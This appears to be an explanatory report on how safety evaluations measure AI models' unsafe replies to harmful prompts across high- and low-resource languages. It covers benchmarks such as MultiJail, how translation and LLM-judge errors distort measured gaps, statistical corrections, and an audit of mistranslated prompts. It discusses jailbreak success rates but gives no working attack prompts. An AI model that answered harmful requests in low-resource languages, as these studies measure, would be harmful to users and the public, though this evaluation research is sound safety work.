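# Translation and judging errors in comparisons of language model safety between high- and low-resource languages

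## How unsafe response rates are measured across languages

Developers train large language models to refuse requests for help with crime, violence or self-harm, and researchers test this training by sending such requests and examining the responses. Most of this work is in English. Since 2023, several studies have reported that the safeguards are weaker in other languages, and weakest in those with little text on the internet. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated the difference at roughly a factor of three. Producing such a figure takes several steps, some of them automated, and an error at any step can affect the result.

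### Harmful prompts and refusals

Measurement starts with a harmful-prompt benchmark, a fixed list of requests that a safe model should not fulfil. AdvBench, a common one, has 520. Researchers send each prompt to the model, label the reply, and report the unsafe response rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that get a reply labelled unsafe. Some papers call this the attack success rate or the jailbreak success rate ("jailbreaking" means getting a model past its safety training). A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so some studies add harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), for example, used 250 safe prompts from XSTest alongside 200 unsafe ones.

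Studies differ in what they count as a refusal. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe a joint test by government AI safety bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries. Under the test's rules, a refusal may include reasons or a legal alternative, but it must not comply at any point, so a warning followed by the instructions does not count. Many studies instead measure whether the reply is safe, which is a broader category. Deng and colleagues count a reply as safe if it refuses or contains nothing unsafe. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, count it as a refusal when the model replies that it does not understand the language, which rarely happens in English.

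### Resource levels

A language's resource level is how much text and how many language tools exist for it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual classification, which sorts languages into six classes by the number of datasets people have labelled for training and the amount of plain text, measured in Wikipedia pages. The top class has seven languages and the bottom one has 2,191. Safety papers usually merge the six classes into three levels. English, German and Japanese are high-resource languages, Thai and Ukrainian are medium-resource, and Zulu and Swahili are low-resource.

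Papers differ in how they classify languages as high-, medium- or low-resource. Yong and colleagues follow Joshi's classes, whereas Deng and colleagues classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use to train models. They count a language as high-resource if its share is over 1%, medium-resource if it is 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource if it is less. Hindi and Arabic are high-resource in Joshi's classes but medium-resource by Common Crawl share, and Bengali drops from medium to low.

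How languages are grouped affects the resource gap, which is the unsafe response rate in low-resource languages minus the rate in high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, Deng and colleagues report rates of 14.9% and 4.3%, a gap of 10.6 points. Their low-resource group has only three languages, including Bengali at 28.3%. With the same replies and labels, moving Bengali to the middle group would lower the low-resource average to 8.3% and the gap to 3.9 points.

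### One prompt through the chain

This example uses a harmless stand-in for a harmful prompt: "Explain how to take a colleague's sandwich from the office fridge without anyone noticing." It assumes that the benchmark treats sandwich theft as seriously harmful and that the test language is Swahili.

The prompt is first written in English because most safety research is in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics venues. For 2024, it counts 118 English-only safety papers and 35 that dealt with another language or with several. Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much work as English. Prompt lists and graders already existed in English, so translation was the easy way to test other languages.

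Translation also has the advantage of giving every language the same requests. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that the prompts native speakers wrote from scratch for the LinguaSafe benchmark have no matched counterparts in the other languages.

A person or a program translates each prompt into the target language, and an error can make a harmful prompt innocent. Suppose the prompt asks how to take someone's lunch without anyone noticing. If the Swahili version says "carry" instead of "take", or omits "without anyone noticing", the model receives an innocent question about lunch. Studies vary widely in how they guard against this. Deng and colleagues hired native speakers to translate their main benchmark, MultiJail, while others use a translation program and check a sample. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in twelve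 South Asian languages, reviewers checked 720 translated prompts and replaced 28, or about 4%.

Even a correctly translated request can be harmful in one place and harmless in another. The Canadian team in the joint test found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright violations in Canada, because the poem's copyright expired there in 2016.

When asked in Swahili how to steal a sandwich, a model may refuse or explain how. It may also just translate the question into English or write a paragraph about fridges. Unclear replies like these can result from a poor command of Swahili as easily as from anything to do with safety. Replies also vary by chance, so a model can answer the same prompt differently on different tries. Many studies take one reply per prompt, though Zhang and colleagues took ten.

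Some studies back-translate the model's reply into English before grading it. If the translation drops a "not", a warning against doing something can become advice to do it. Deng and colleagues accepted this risk, reasoning that judging safety is fairly simple and does not need a high-quality translation. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) skips back-translation because labels were more accurate without it in preliminary experiments.

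**The judge's label.** The judge is a language model or a trained classifier that labels replies as safe or unsafe. It usually does nearly all of the grading because human graders are slow and expensive, especially in ten languages. Labels vary by study. Deng and colleagues add a third label, "invalid", for unnatural or irrelevant replies. *IndicSafe* uses four (safe, unsafe, refusal, ambiguous). Zhang and colleagues use a scale on which 4 and 5 count as safe, 1 to 3 as unsafe, and 0 as missing.

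A judge can misread a Swahili answer, or notice its polite warning and overlook the harmful instructions that follow. The judge's label can also depend on which version of the prompt it sees. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* gives the judge the English original. If a translation error had turned a request for help with theft into a Swahili question about lunch, the judge would see the English request next to a harmless answer and would probably label the answer safe, even though the model never received the harmful request.

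Researchers then calculate the percentage of replies labeled "unsafe" in each language and compare the rates. If 8 of 100 Swahili replies and 1 of 100 English replies are labeled unsafe, the rates are 8% and 1%, a difference of 7 points. Leaving unclear replies out of the total raises the rate. Averaging over languages can also hide large differences between them. In their 2025 survey, Yong and colleagues recalculated published results for Vicuna, an open model, whose harmlessness score averaged 69.3 over nine or ten languages but was 18.4 in Bengali.

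The English run needs no translation or back-translation. It still needs a judge, but one working in English, the language for which developers have built and tested most of these tools. Translation errors therefore affect only the non-English side of the difference in unsafe response rates, and judging errors may well be larger on that side.

### Measuring the judge and the translation

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe replies that a judge labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe replies that it labels safe. If native speakers review 100 Swahili replies and find 20 unsafe and 80 safe, the judge's sensitivity depends on how it labels the 20, and its specificity depends on how it labels the 80.

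- Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe replies that the judge labels unsafe. If it catches 18 of the 20, its sensitivity is 90%.
- Specificity is the share of truly safe replies that the judge labels safe. If it passes 76 of the 80, its specificity is 95%.

Suppose 20 of 100 replies are unsafe, and a judge labels 22 unsafe, 18 correctly and 4 wrongly. The study would then report an unsafe rate of 22% when the true rate is 20%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw share of replies an imperfect judge labels unsafe is generally biased. Assessing a judge's errors requires both its sensitivity (the share of unsafe replies it labels unsafe) and its specificity (the share of safe replies it labels safe). A judge that labeled every reply unsafe would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, and the study would report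 a rate of 100% whatever the model had written.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In the example, the judge and the native speakers agree on 94 replies. Two raters who assigned 22 and 20 "unsafe" labels at random would agree on about 67. The judge and the native speakers therefore agree on 27 more replies than expected by chance, out of a possible 33, so kappa is about 0.82. Correcting for chance matters most where unsafe replies are rare, as they often are in English. If only 2 replies in 100 are unsafe, a judge that labels everything safe agrees with the humans 98% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

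Kappa measures how much two raters agree, and they can agree on a mistake. Deng and colleagues found a high kappa of 0.86 between GPT-4 and human graders in a pilot with 30 languages. But both worked from Google's English translations of the replies, so if a translation had turned a refusal into advice, both would have graded the reply as advice.

Researchers can check translated prompts with quality estimation, which scores a translation automatically without a human reference translation. The scoring program takes the English sentence about the sandwich and its Swahili version and returns a number, say 0.85 for a close rendering and 0.40 for a garbled one, and researchers can redo or discard translations that score too low. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) applies one such program, COMET-Kiwi, to every prompt in five Indian languages, while native speakers checked only a small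 sample. A good score is some reassurance, but a fluent translation that omits only "without anyone noticing" might still get one. Researchers use a separate measure, translation fidelity, for the share of translated prompts that still make the original request.

### What a gap in the labels can come from

A higher unsafe response rate in Swahili than in English may mean that the model is less safe in Swahili, that the Swahili prompts no longer ask for the same thing, or that grading errors are more common in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues start from the premise that a single jailbreak rate combines the effects of the model's safety training, the difficulty of the prompt, the translation and the choice of judge.

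These other sources of error may be large. In the joint government test, human labels put results in the other languages within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The automatic judge and the human annotators disagreed on 15.0% of the Telugu replies and 18.9% of the Japanese ones. Some of these disagreements may cancel out, since a judge can err in both directions. Disagreement was highest for Japanese, a high-resource language, so judges do not necessarily get steadily worse as resources shrink.

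*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports a small experiment, run on a laptop, that followed the usual steps. Gaikwad machine-translated prompts from the HarmBench benchmark into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, sent these and the English originals to an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had a small classifier label the replies. The classifier labelled none of the replies to the 75 English prompts as unsafe, but it labelled 35 of the 375 replies to the translated prompts (9.3%) as unsafe. Gaikwad left out 25 copyright prompts because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, so its lack of ability would have made it look safer in Yoruba.

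Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 35 flagged replies outside English and 0 in English (p = 0.0013). A faulty classifier is harder to rule out. If it wrongly flagged about one in eleven safe replies outside English and none in English, a model that gave only safe replies in all six languages would produce the same result. Gaikwad says that the experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from the translations, the classifier or the model. He partly checked the translations by keeping only prompts for which two translators' versions overlapped enough, and the rates changed by at most 2.4 percentage points. He made no similar check on the classifier. His 24% rate for Yoruba on one group of prompts is based on six flagged replies, and no Yoruba speaker has verified the labels.

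## How errors enlarge or shrink a measured gap, and how to correct for them

A classifier that wrongly flags one safe reply in eleven could produce Gaikwad's whole result. We can calculate how far a given error moves a measured rate with simple arithmetic. We can use the same arithmetic to correct the measured rate if native speakers have labelled enough replies to estimate how often the judge is wrong.

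### Judging errors within one language

Let p be the true unsafe response rate in a language, s the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. Unsafe replies make up a share p of all replies, and the judge flags a share s of them. Safe replies make up the other 1 − p, and the judge wrongly flags a share 1 − c of those. Adding the two gives

measured rate = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Missed unsafe replies lower the measured rate, and false alarms raise it. Lee and colleagues calculate that these errors cancel out when the true rate is (1 − c)/(2 − s − c), where s is the judge's sensitivity and c is its specificity. The judge overstates the rate below that point and understates it above. In the sandwich example, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so the errors cancel out at a true rate of one third. A true rate of 20% is therefore measured as 22%, and a true rate of 50%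 as 47.5%.

Most models refuse most harmful prompts, so studies usually deal with low rates of unsafe replies, where the judge's specificity affects the measured rate far more than its sensitivity does. At a true rate of 3%, there are about 32 safe replies for every unsafe one, so losing one point of specificity adds 0.97 percentage points to the measured rate, while losing one point of sensitivity removes only 0.03.

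### Equal errors in both languages

The formula can also be written as (s + c − 1)·p + (1 − c). If s and c are the same in both languages, the last term is the same too and drops out when one rate is subtracted from the other:

measured gap = (s + c − 1) × true gap

Statisticians call s + c − 1 Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe replies equally often. With an imperfect judge that does better than chance, the measured gap has the right sign but is too small.

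Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92% in both languages, and the true rates of unsafe responses are 3% in one language and 15% in the other. The measured rates are then 10.5% and 20.3%, so the gap shrinks from 12 points to 9.8. The ratio shrinks more, from five to about two, because false alarms raise both rates by a similar amount. Judging errors therefore distort claims such as "three times as unsafe" more than claims about differences in points.

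Judging errors can shrink a measured gap by more than half. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which measures how systems respond to jailbreak attempts, the developers chose the best-balanced of several combinations of judges. That combination passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Its Youden's index is 0.46, so if its error rates were the same in both languages, a true gap of 12 points would measure as 5.5. A system that never gave an unsafe response would have a measured unsafe rate of 37.9%. The developers had tuned the judges to miss few hazardous responses, which tends to produce more false alarms, and people also find responses to jailbreak attempts hard to grade. They compare every system with a fixed reference to cancel some of the shared error, but warn that the error may vary between attacks, hazards and systems, in which case it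 may not cancel.

### Unequal errors

Differential error is an error rate that differs between the languages being compared. It can enlarge or shrink the measured gap. The table compares one high-resource language with two possible low-resource ones.

| Language | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 3% | 95% | 99% | 3.8% |
| Low-resource, many false alarms | 3% | 90% | 92% | 10.5% |
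| Low-resource, many missed replies | 15% | 50% | 99% | 8.4% |

In the language with many false alarms, the model is exactly as safe as in the high-resource one, with 3% of its replies unsafe. The judge catches 90% of the unsafe replies (2.7% of all replies) and wrongly flags 8% of the safe ones (7.8% of all replies). The measured unsafe rate is therefore 10.5%, and about three in four of the flagged replies are harmless. The measured gap between the two languages is 6.6 points, although the true gap is zero.

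In the case where the judge misses many unsafe replies, the model's true unsafe rate is 15% in the low-resource language and 3% in the high-resource one. The judge detects only half of the unsafe replies in the low-resource language, which contribute 7.5 points to the measured rate. False alarms add 0.85 points, for a total of about 8.4%. The measured gap between the languages is then 4.5 points, although the true gap is 12. If the judge detected fewer than about 20% of the unsafe replies in the low-resource language, the model would appear safer in that language than in the high-resource one.

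The language with the lower measured rate, 8.4%, is actually less safe than the one measured at 10.5%.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, splits a measured difference into the true difference, scaled down by Youden's index, and a second term that comes entirely from differential error. The second term matters more when the true difference is small. In the masked case, the true gap of 12 points shrinks to 11.3, and the lower sensitivity then removes another 6.75 points. In the false-gap case, there is no true difference, so the whole measured gap comes from the second term.

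A judge can have the same overall accuracy in both languages and still create a gap. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example with two systems. Half of the attacks on each system succeed, and the judge labels 80% of replies correctly for both. Yet the measured success rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. Those figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system, compared with 90% and 70% on the second. The measured rates differ because more of the judge's mistakes on the second system are false alarms.

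A disagreement rate also doesn't show whether errors raise or lower the measured rate. If the 15.0% disagreement that Vij and colleagues found in Telugu consisted entirely of false alarms, the measured Telugu rate would be 15 points too high, but it would be correct if half were false alarms and half were missed replies. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a model judged whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. It made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled, so the 24 mistakes moved the overall rate by only 4 points.

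Error rates probably differ between languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges in 25 languages and found their verdicts least consistent in low-resource ones. *IndicSafe* documents both false alarms and missed unsafe replies in South Asian languages. Error rates also differ by topic, even where language plays no part. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its automatic evaluator with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts and found that the evaluator missed 11.4% of the successful attempts about cybersecurity and 33% of those about biology.

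Li found the same with judges that compared successive versions of coding agents. Running the agents' code showed which version was better, and in 32 of 60 comparisons Li detected a judging error that differed between the versions. In a separate test on two customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point difference because it penalised a procedural habit that had no bearing on success. A judge that marks down an unfamiliar procedure might well do the same to an unfamiliar way of refusing, though neither test involved translation.

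### Prompts that lost their request

Translation errors need their own formula. Let f be the translation fidelity, p the rate of unsafe labels on prompts that kept their request, and q the rate of unsafe labels on prompts that lost it. Then

measured rate = f·p + (1 − f)·q

Suppose a fraction f of prompts keep their meaning in translation, and the unsafe-reply rate is p for those prompts and q for the rest. The measured rate is then fp + (1 − f)q, which differs from p by (1 − f)(q − p). Prompts that lose their meaning therefore make the measured rate overstate p when q is higher than p and understate it when q is lower.

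For example, translation might preserve the meaning of 90% of prompts, with 5% of the replies to those prompts labeled unsafe. If half of the replies to the other 10% are labeled unsafe, the measured rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, nearly double the rate for correctly translated prompts. If none are, the measured rate is 4.5%.

For prompts that turn into innocent questions about lunch, q would be close to zero. It could be high if the garbled prompt asked for something else harmful, or if the judge tended to flag confused replies.

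The distortion cannot exceed 1 − f, because q and p both lie between 0 and 1. Knowing the fidelity therefore limits the possible distortion even when q is unknown. If the *IndicSafe* reviewers had left their 28 rejected prompts among the 720, the measured rate on that set could have moved by at most 3.9 percentage points. A single number for the judge's accuracy in English does not provide such a limit.

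The bound is also asymmetric. If the true rate of unsafe responses is 5% and a tenth of the prompts lose their meaning in translation, the errors can raise the measured rate by up to 9.5 points but lower it by at most half a point, because few responses were unsafe to begin with. Translation errors can hide a large share of unsafe responses in absolute terms only when the model is quite unsafe. If the true rate were 60% and 30% of the prompts became harmless in translation, the measured rate would be 42%.

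The formula assumes that the lost prompts are a random selection, which may not be true. If translation programs mostly garble prompts that contain slang or technical terms, and the model tends to comply with such prompts when they are intact, then the compliance rate measured on the remaining prompts will be too low, and the error can't be seen from the formula.

Translation and judging errors can also offset each other. In the masked case above, the true rate is 15% and the measured rate is 8.4%. Suppose a tenth of the prompts also lost their request in translation, and the judge flags 75% of the replies to them. The measured rate becomes 0.9 × 8.35% + 0.1 × 75%, or 15.0%. This matches the true rate only by accident, and repairing the translations would return the measured rate to 8.4%, further from the truth.

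### Correcting the rate from human labels

Solving the judging formula for p gives a correction:

p = (measured rate + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

The correction subtracts the expected false alarms, then scales up the result to account for missed replies. Rogan and Gladen (1978) developed it for medicine in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, because the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who are ill. In the masked case, the correction gives (0.0835 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.50 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0735/0.49 = 15%, the true rate. In the false-gap case, it gives 3%.

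Lost prompts need a separate correction. The simplest is to have native speakers find and exclude them. If researchers know f and q, they can instead subtract (1 − f)·q from the measured rate and divide the result by f before correcting for the judge's errors.

Both worked corrections are exact because s and c are known exactly, which never happens in practice. Researchers estimate them from a sample of replies that people have labelled, and a small sample can make the corrected rate badly wrong. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HIV testing. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In an earlier validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected women. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%.

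That correction depends on the one false positive among the 32 uninfected women. With none, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been below zero. Edwards and colleagues put the standard error at 3.7 points, which is larger than the estimate, and by their formula about four fifths of the variance comes from those 32 women.

A corrected rate is negative whenever the measured rate is lower than the assumed false alarm rate, and researchers who correct for model judges' errors also get such results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used more labels. Its judge decided whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar, and human labels gave a sensitivity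 of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. The researchers set negative results to zero and resampled the papers and the judge's error rates 10,000 times, so that the final intervals included the uncertainty in all of them.

If a judge flags nothing, no formula can recover the true failure rate from its verdicts. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored customer-transaction agents and reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. For that batch, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. The same would be true for a safety judge that understood no Swahili and passed every response.

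Some researchers correct only for false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplies each measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. Several rates fell sharply, and in one comparison the attack with the highest reported success rate ended up with the lowest. In the example above with a false gap, this method would lower the measured rate from 10.5% to 2.7%, nearly removing the gap. But in the example where errors hide a real gap, it would lower the measured rate from 8.4% to 7.5%, when the true rate is 15%. Studies that check only flagged replies by hand also fail to count harmful replies that the judge missed.

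### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach does not use sensitivity and specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) averages a model's predictions over a large dataset, then subtracts their average error, measured on a small labelled sample.

Suppose the judge alone labels 1,000 Swahili replies and flags 84 as unsafe (8.4%). Native speakers and the judge both label another 200, drawn at random from the same kind of replies. The judge flags 17 of these (8.5%), while the speakers find 30 unsafe (15%). The judge's rate is 6.5 points too low on this sample, so the corrected rate is 8.4 + 6.5 = 14.9%.

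The method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* works whatever mistakes the judge makes, but a bad judge adds noise that can make the confidence intervals wider than those from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight that reduces the judge's influence when its labels are uninformative.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods for model judges and proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Its formulas give the following margins for the masked language, with a true rate of 15%, 1,000 replies labelled only by the judge and 200 labelled by both the judge and people.

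| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | ±4.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±7.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.0 points |

With this judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than using the human labels alone. Even the best method narrows the margin by less than a point.

Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by deriving when a corrected judge, run on an unlimited number of replies, does better than simply counting the human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the labelled sample is large, both must be at least about 91% when the true rate is 15%, and about 97% when it is 3%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met this condition, although a judge did meet it on an easier benchmark. When unsafe replies are rare and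 the judge reads the language poorly, most of the information is likely to come from the native speakers.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction, because it still works when unsafe replies are more common in the labelled sample than in the study. Prediction-powered inference subtracts an average error, which depends on the mix of safe and unsafe replies. In their simulation, the true rate was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled sample. Prediction-powered inference gave biased estimates when the two rates differed, but the Rogan–Gladen correction did not. The disagreement with Chen and colleagues is therefore mostly about where the labels come from. PPI++ is the better choice when the labels come from a random sample of the study's own replies in each language, because the mix is then the same. Rogan–Gladen is better when the labels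 are left over from an earlier study in the same language, provided the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the new replies.

### Why each language needs its own labels

Labels are cheap in English, but validating the judge only there and applying the results to every language would barely change the gaps in the examples above. With the English sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 99%, the correction lowers the rate in the false-gap language from 10.5% to 10.1% and the high-resource rate from 3.8% to its true 3%, so the false gap grows from 6.6 to 7.1 points. The same correction raises the masked gap from 4.5 to 4.8 points, but the true gap is 12.

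Li gives the general rule that correcting with borrowed error rates removes the shrinkage but divides the differential error by Youden's index, which makes that error larger. When Li corrected results for new versions of coding agents with error rates from the old versions, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Regularly retesting a judge on a fixed set of labelled English replies can show that the judge has stayed the same, but it doesn't measure how well the judge handles Swahili, so it would not reveal a difference in error rates between the two languages.

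A correction can also move a measured gap further from the truth and still give a confidence interval that excludes zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers, where one model was 4.8 points more accurate. One of the judges was close to useless on that model's answers (a Youden's index of 0.09) and better on the other's (0.38). Its raw labels put the better model 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared set of labels put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. With separate labels for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put the better model ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index for each group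 and the difference between groups, and making weaker claims when the index is low or the difference is large.

Separate samples also have to contain enough unsafe replies, because only those are used to estimate the judge's sensitivity. Suppose that native speakers label 30 Swahili replies and find 3 unsafe, and the judge has caught all 3. Its estimated sensitivity is 100%. But a judge that catches only 29% of unsafe replies would still catch all three about once in 40 tries (0.29³ ≈ 2.5%). The exact 95% interval (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) therefore runs from about 29% to 100%.

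If the measured rate is 8.4% and specificity is 99%, that range of sensitivities means the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 26%. Specificity is uncertain too. If the judge also passed all 27 safe replies, the interval for specificity would run from 87% to 100%, and at 87% false alarms alone would be enough to account for every flagged reply. Thirty labels are therefore too few to correct the measured rate reliably, though they can be enough to identify a very bad judge.

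The judge would have to catch 35 out of 35 unsafe replies for the lower end of the interval for its sensitivity to reach about 90%. To find 35 unsafe replies, native speakers must label around 350 replies if 10% are unsafe, and nearly 1,200 if 3% are. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels can narrow the interval for a corrected rate to less than 10 percentage points, but their example assumes a measured rate of 30% and equal numbers of safe and unsafe replies.

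Researchers can save effort by labelling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies, since unsafe replies are more common among the flagged ones. They then have to weight the sample back to the original proportions. In the masked language, 50 flagged replies would contain about 45 unsafe ones, and 50 unflagged replies about 4. Without weighting, the judge seems to catch 45 of 49 unsafe replies, a sensitivity of 92%, but it actually catches half.

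*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes a checklist for multilingual studies. It covers whether people evaluated at least part of the data in each language, and whether the researchers documented how well those people knew the language.

### Working backwards from a published gap

Where no labels exist, Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible error rates. Researchers can also calculate how large an error would have to be to create the whole gap. For example, Deng and colleagues reported unsafe response rates for ChatGPT of 14.9% in low-resource languages and 4.3% in the others. If the true rate was 4.3% in both groups and the judge caught every unsafe reply, it would have had to wrongly flag about 11% of the safe replies in the low-resource languages and none in the others.

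That is possible but not certain. The evaluator for *AI Security Leaderboard* wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of safe replies for every model, while the one for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* wrongly flagged 37.9%. It is less likely that the prompts lost their requests in translation. At least 11% of the low-resource prompts would have had to lose their request, even though native speakers translated them, and the judge would have had to label every reply to those prompts unsafe.

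## Prompts that lose their harmful request in translation

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to check the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of MultiJail. The speakers found faults in about one translation in nine, and some of the faulty prompts no longer contained a harmful request. MultiJail's prompts should be among the most faithful in the field, because Deng and colleagues hired other native speakers to translate them.

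### The audit of MultiJail

One speaker per language compared all 315 English prompts with their translations, 945 pairs in total, and rated each translation from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the translation was fluent and kept the meaning, intent and tone of the English. A 3 meant it was clumsy but the harmful intent was still recognisable, a 2 meant errors changed or obscured the meaning, and a 1 meant nobody could understand it. The instructions were to ignore how harmful a prompt was and to choose the lower rating when unsure.

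Raters judged 40 translations (4.2%) to be poor or unintelligible and found notable faults in another 66 (7.0%). If only the 40 worst lost their harmful request, translation fidelity is about 96%, and if all 106 did, it is about 89%. The ratings can't give a more precise estimate, because the instructions allow either a 2 or a 3 for a translation that loses the request by asking how to "start" a car instead of how to hot-wire it. Lost requests could therefore shift the measured rate, averaged over these three languages, by at most 4 to 11 points.

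Six of the poor translations were also among the 50 pairs with the largest "cross-lingual safety gap". The gap is a statistical estimate of how much harder a prompt is to refuse in one language than expected from its difficulty in English and the general difficulty of that language. The table shows the share of replies labelled unsafe, pooled over 61 configurations of 16 models.

| English wording | Language | What the translation asks about | Rating | Unsafe |
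|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hot-wire a car" | Bengali | warming a car | 2 | 57% |
| "nuke a country" | Bengali | letting a country build nuclear weapons | 2 | 31% |
| "sell drugs to kids" | Bengali | selling medicine to children | 2 | 30% |
| "hot-wire a car" | Chinese | starting a car by connecting wires | 2 | 12% |
| "roofie someone's drink" | Chinese | secretly drinking someone's drink | 1 | 9% |
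| "roofie someone's drink" | Bengali | drinking someone's drink | 2 | 6% |

On average, about 9% of replies to MultiJail's theft prompts were labeled unsafe. Replies to the Bengali question about warming a car were labeled unsafe six times as often, while the rates for both versions of the drink prompt, which no longer mentioned drugging at all, were at or below the average. Losing the harmful request in translation can therefore make an unsafe label more or less likely.

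Zhang and colleagues picked out these six poor translations because their replies were unsafe more often than expected, so the other 34 probably drew fewer unsafe labels. But if translation quality were unrelated to the size of the gap, only about two poor translations would be expected in the top 50, rather than six, so some mistranslations do seem to raise the measured rate of unsafe replies.

These figures also make it less likely that lost prompts explain the gap that Deng and colleagues found for ChatGPT. To explain it, translation would have had to lose 11% of the prompts, which is just possible on the audit's most pessimistic reading, and every reply to those prompts would have had to be labeled unsafe. Even these six hand-picked prompts drew unsafe labels only 24% of the time on average. If 11% of prompts were lost and drew unsafe labels at that rate, a true unsafe rate of 4.3% would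 measure as about 6.5%, not the reported 14.9%. The models differ, though, and ChatGPT in 2023 may have reacted differently to a garbled question. The audit also covered only Bengali, one of the three low-resource languages, and nobody rated the Swahili or Javanese translations.

Only one speaker rated the prompts in each language, so there is no way to tell how often a second speaker would have agreed. For example, the Chinese version of the car prompt asks how to start a car by connecting wires without triggering the alarm. That fairly describes hot-wiring, and another speaker might well have rated it higher than 2.

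The same English prompt accounts for seven of the fifteen largest safety gaps in the study, in Swahili, Bengali, Thai, Javanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Italian. Several translators may have mistranslated the same word. But the Thai version, which has nearly as large a gap as the Bengali one, is not on the list of poor translations. Either the Thai speaker gave a 3 to a version that had also lost the harmful request, or models mishandle this prompt for some reason other than mistranslation.

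Some of the English prompts had little harmful intent even before translation. One asks how to prevent criminals from using the writer's credit card. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the English wording alone, it placed 45 of the 315 prompts (14.3%) in the two most harmless categories. These prompts appear in every language, so they don't create a gap between languages by themselves, but they make an unsafe response rate harder to interpret.

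### Which version the judge reads

Suppose a model receives the Bengali question about warming a car and advises letting the engine idle for a few minutes. A judge would probably label this advice safe if it were shown the Bengali prompt. If it were shown the English request for help with car theft instead, it might still label the advice safe, but it might also label it unsafe because the model seems to be cooperating, or invalid because the answer doesn't fit the question.

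The template in Zhang and colleagues' paper shows the judge the user's prompt and the model's reply, but the paper does not specify whether that prompt is the English original or the translation. This affects how to interpret the 57%. If the judge saw the Bengali, it is hard to see why it would label so many answers to an innocent question unsafe, unless the models had guessed the original meaning and explained how to hot-wire a car. If it saw the English, many of the 57% could be false alarms. The grading scale would have made false alarms more likely, because both of its "safe" scores describe refusals and neither fits a helpful answer to a harmless question. The judge could also mark a reply as invalid, which excluded it from the analysis, but it rarely did so, since invalid and missing replies together made up only 0.7% of the data.

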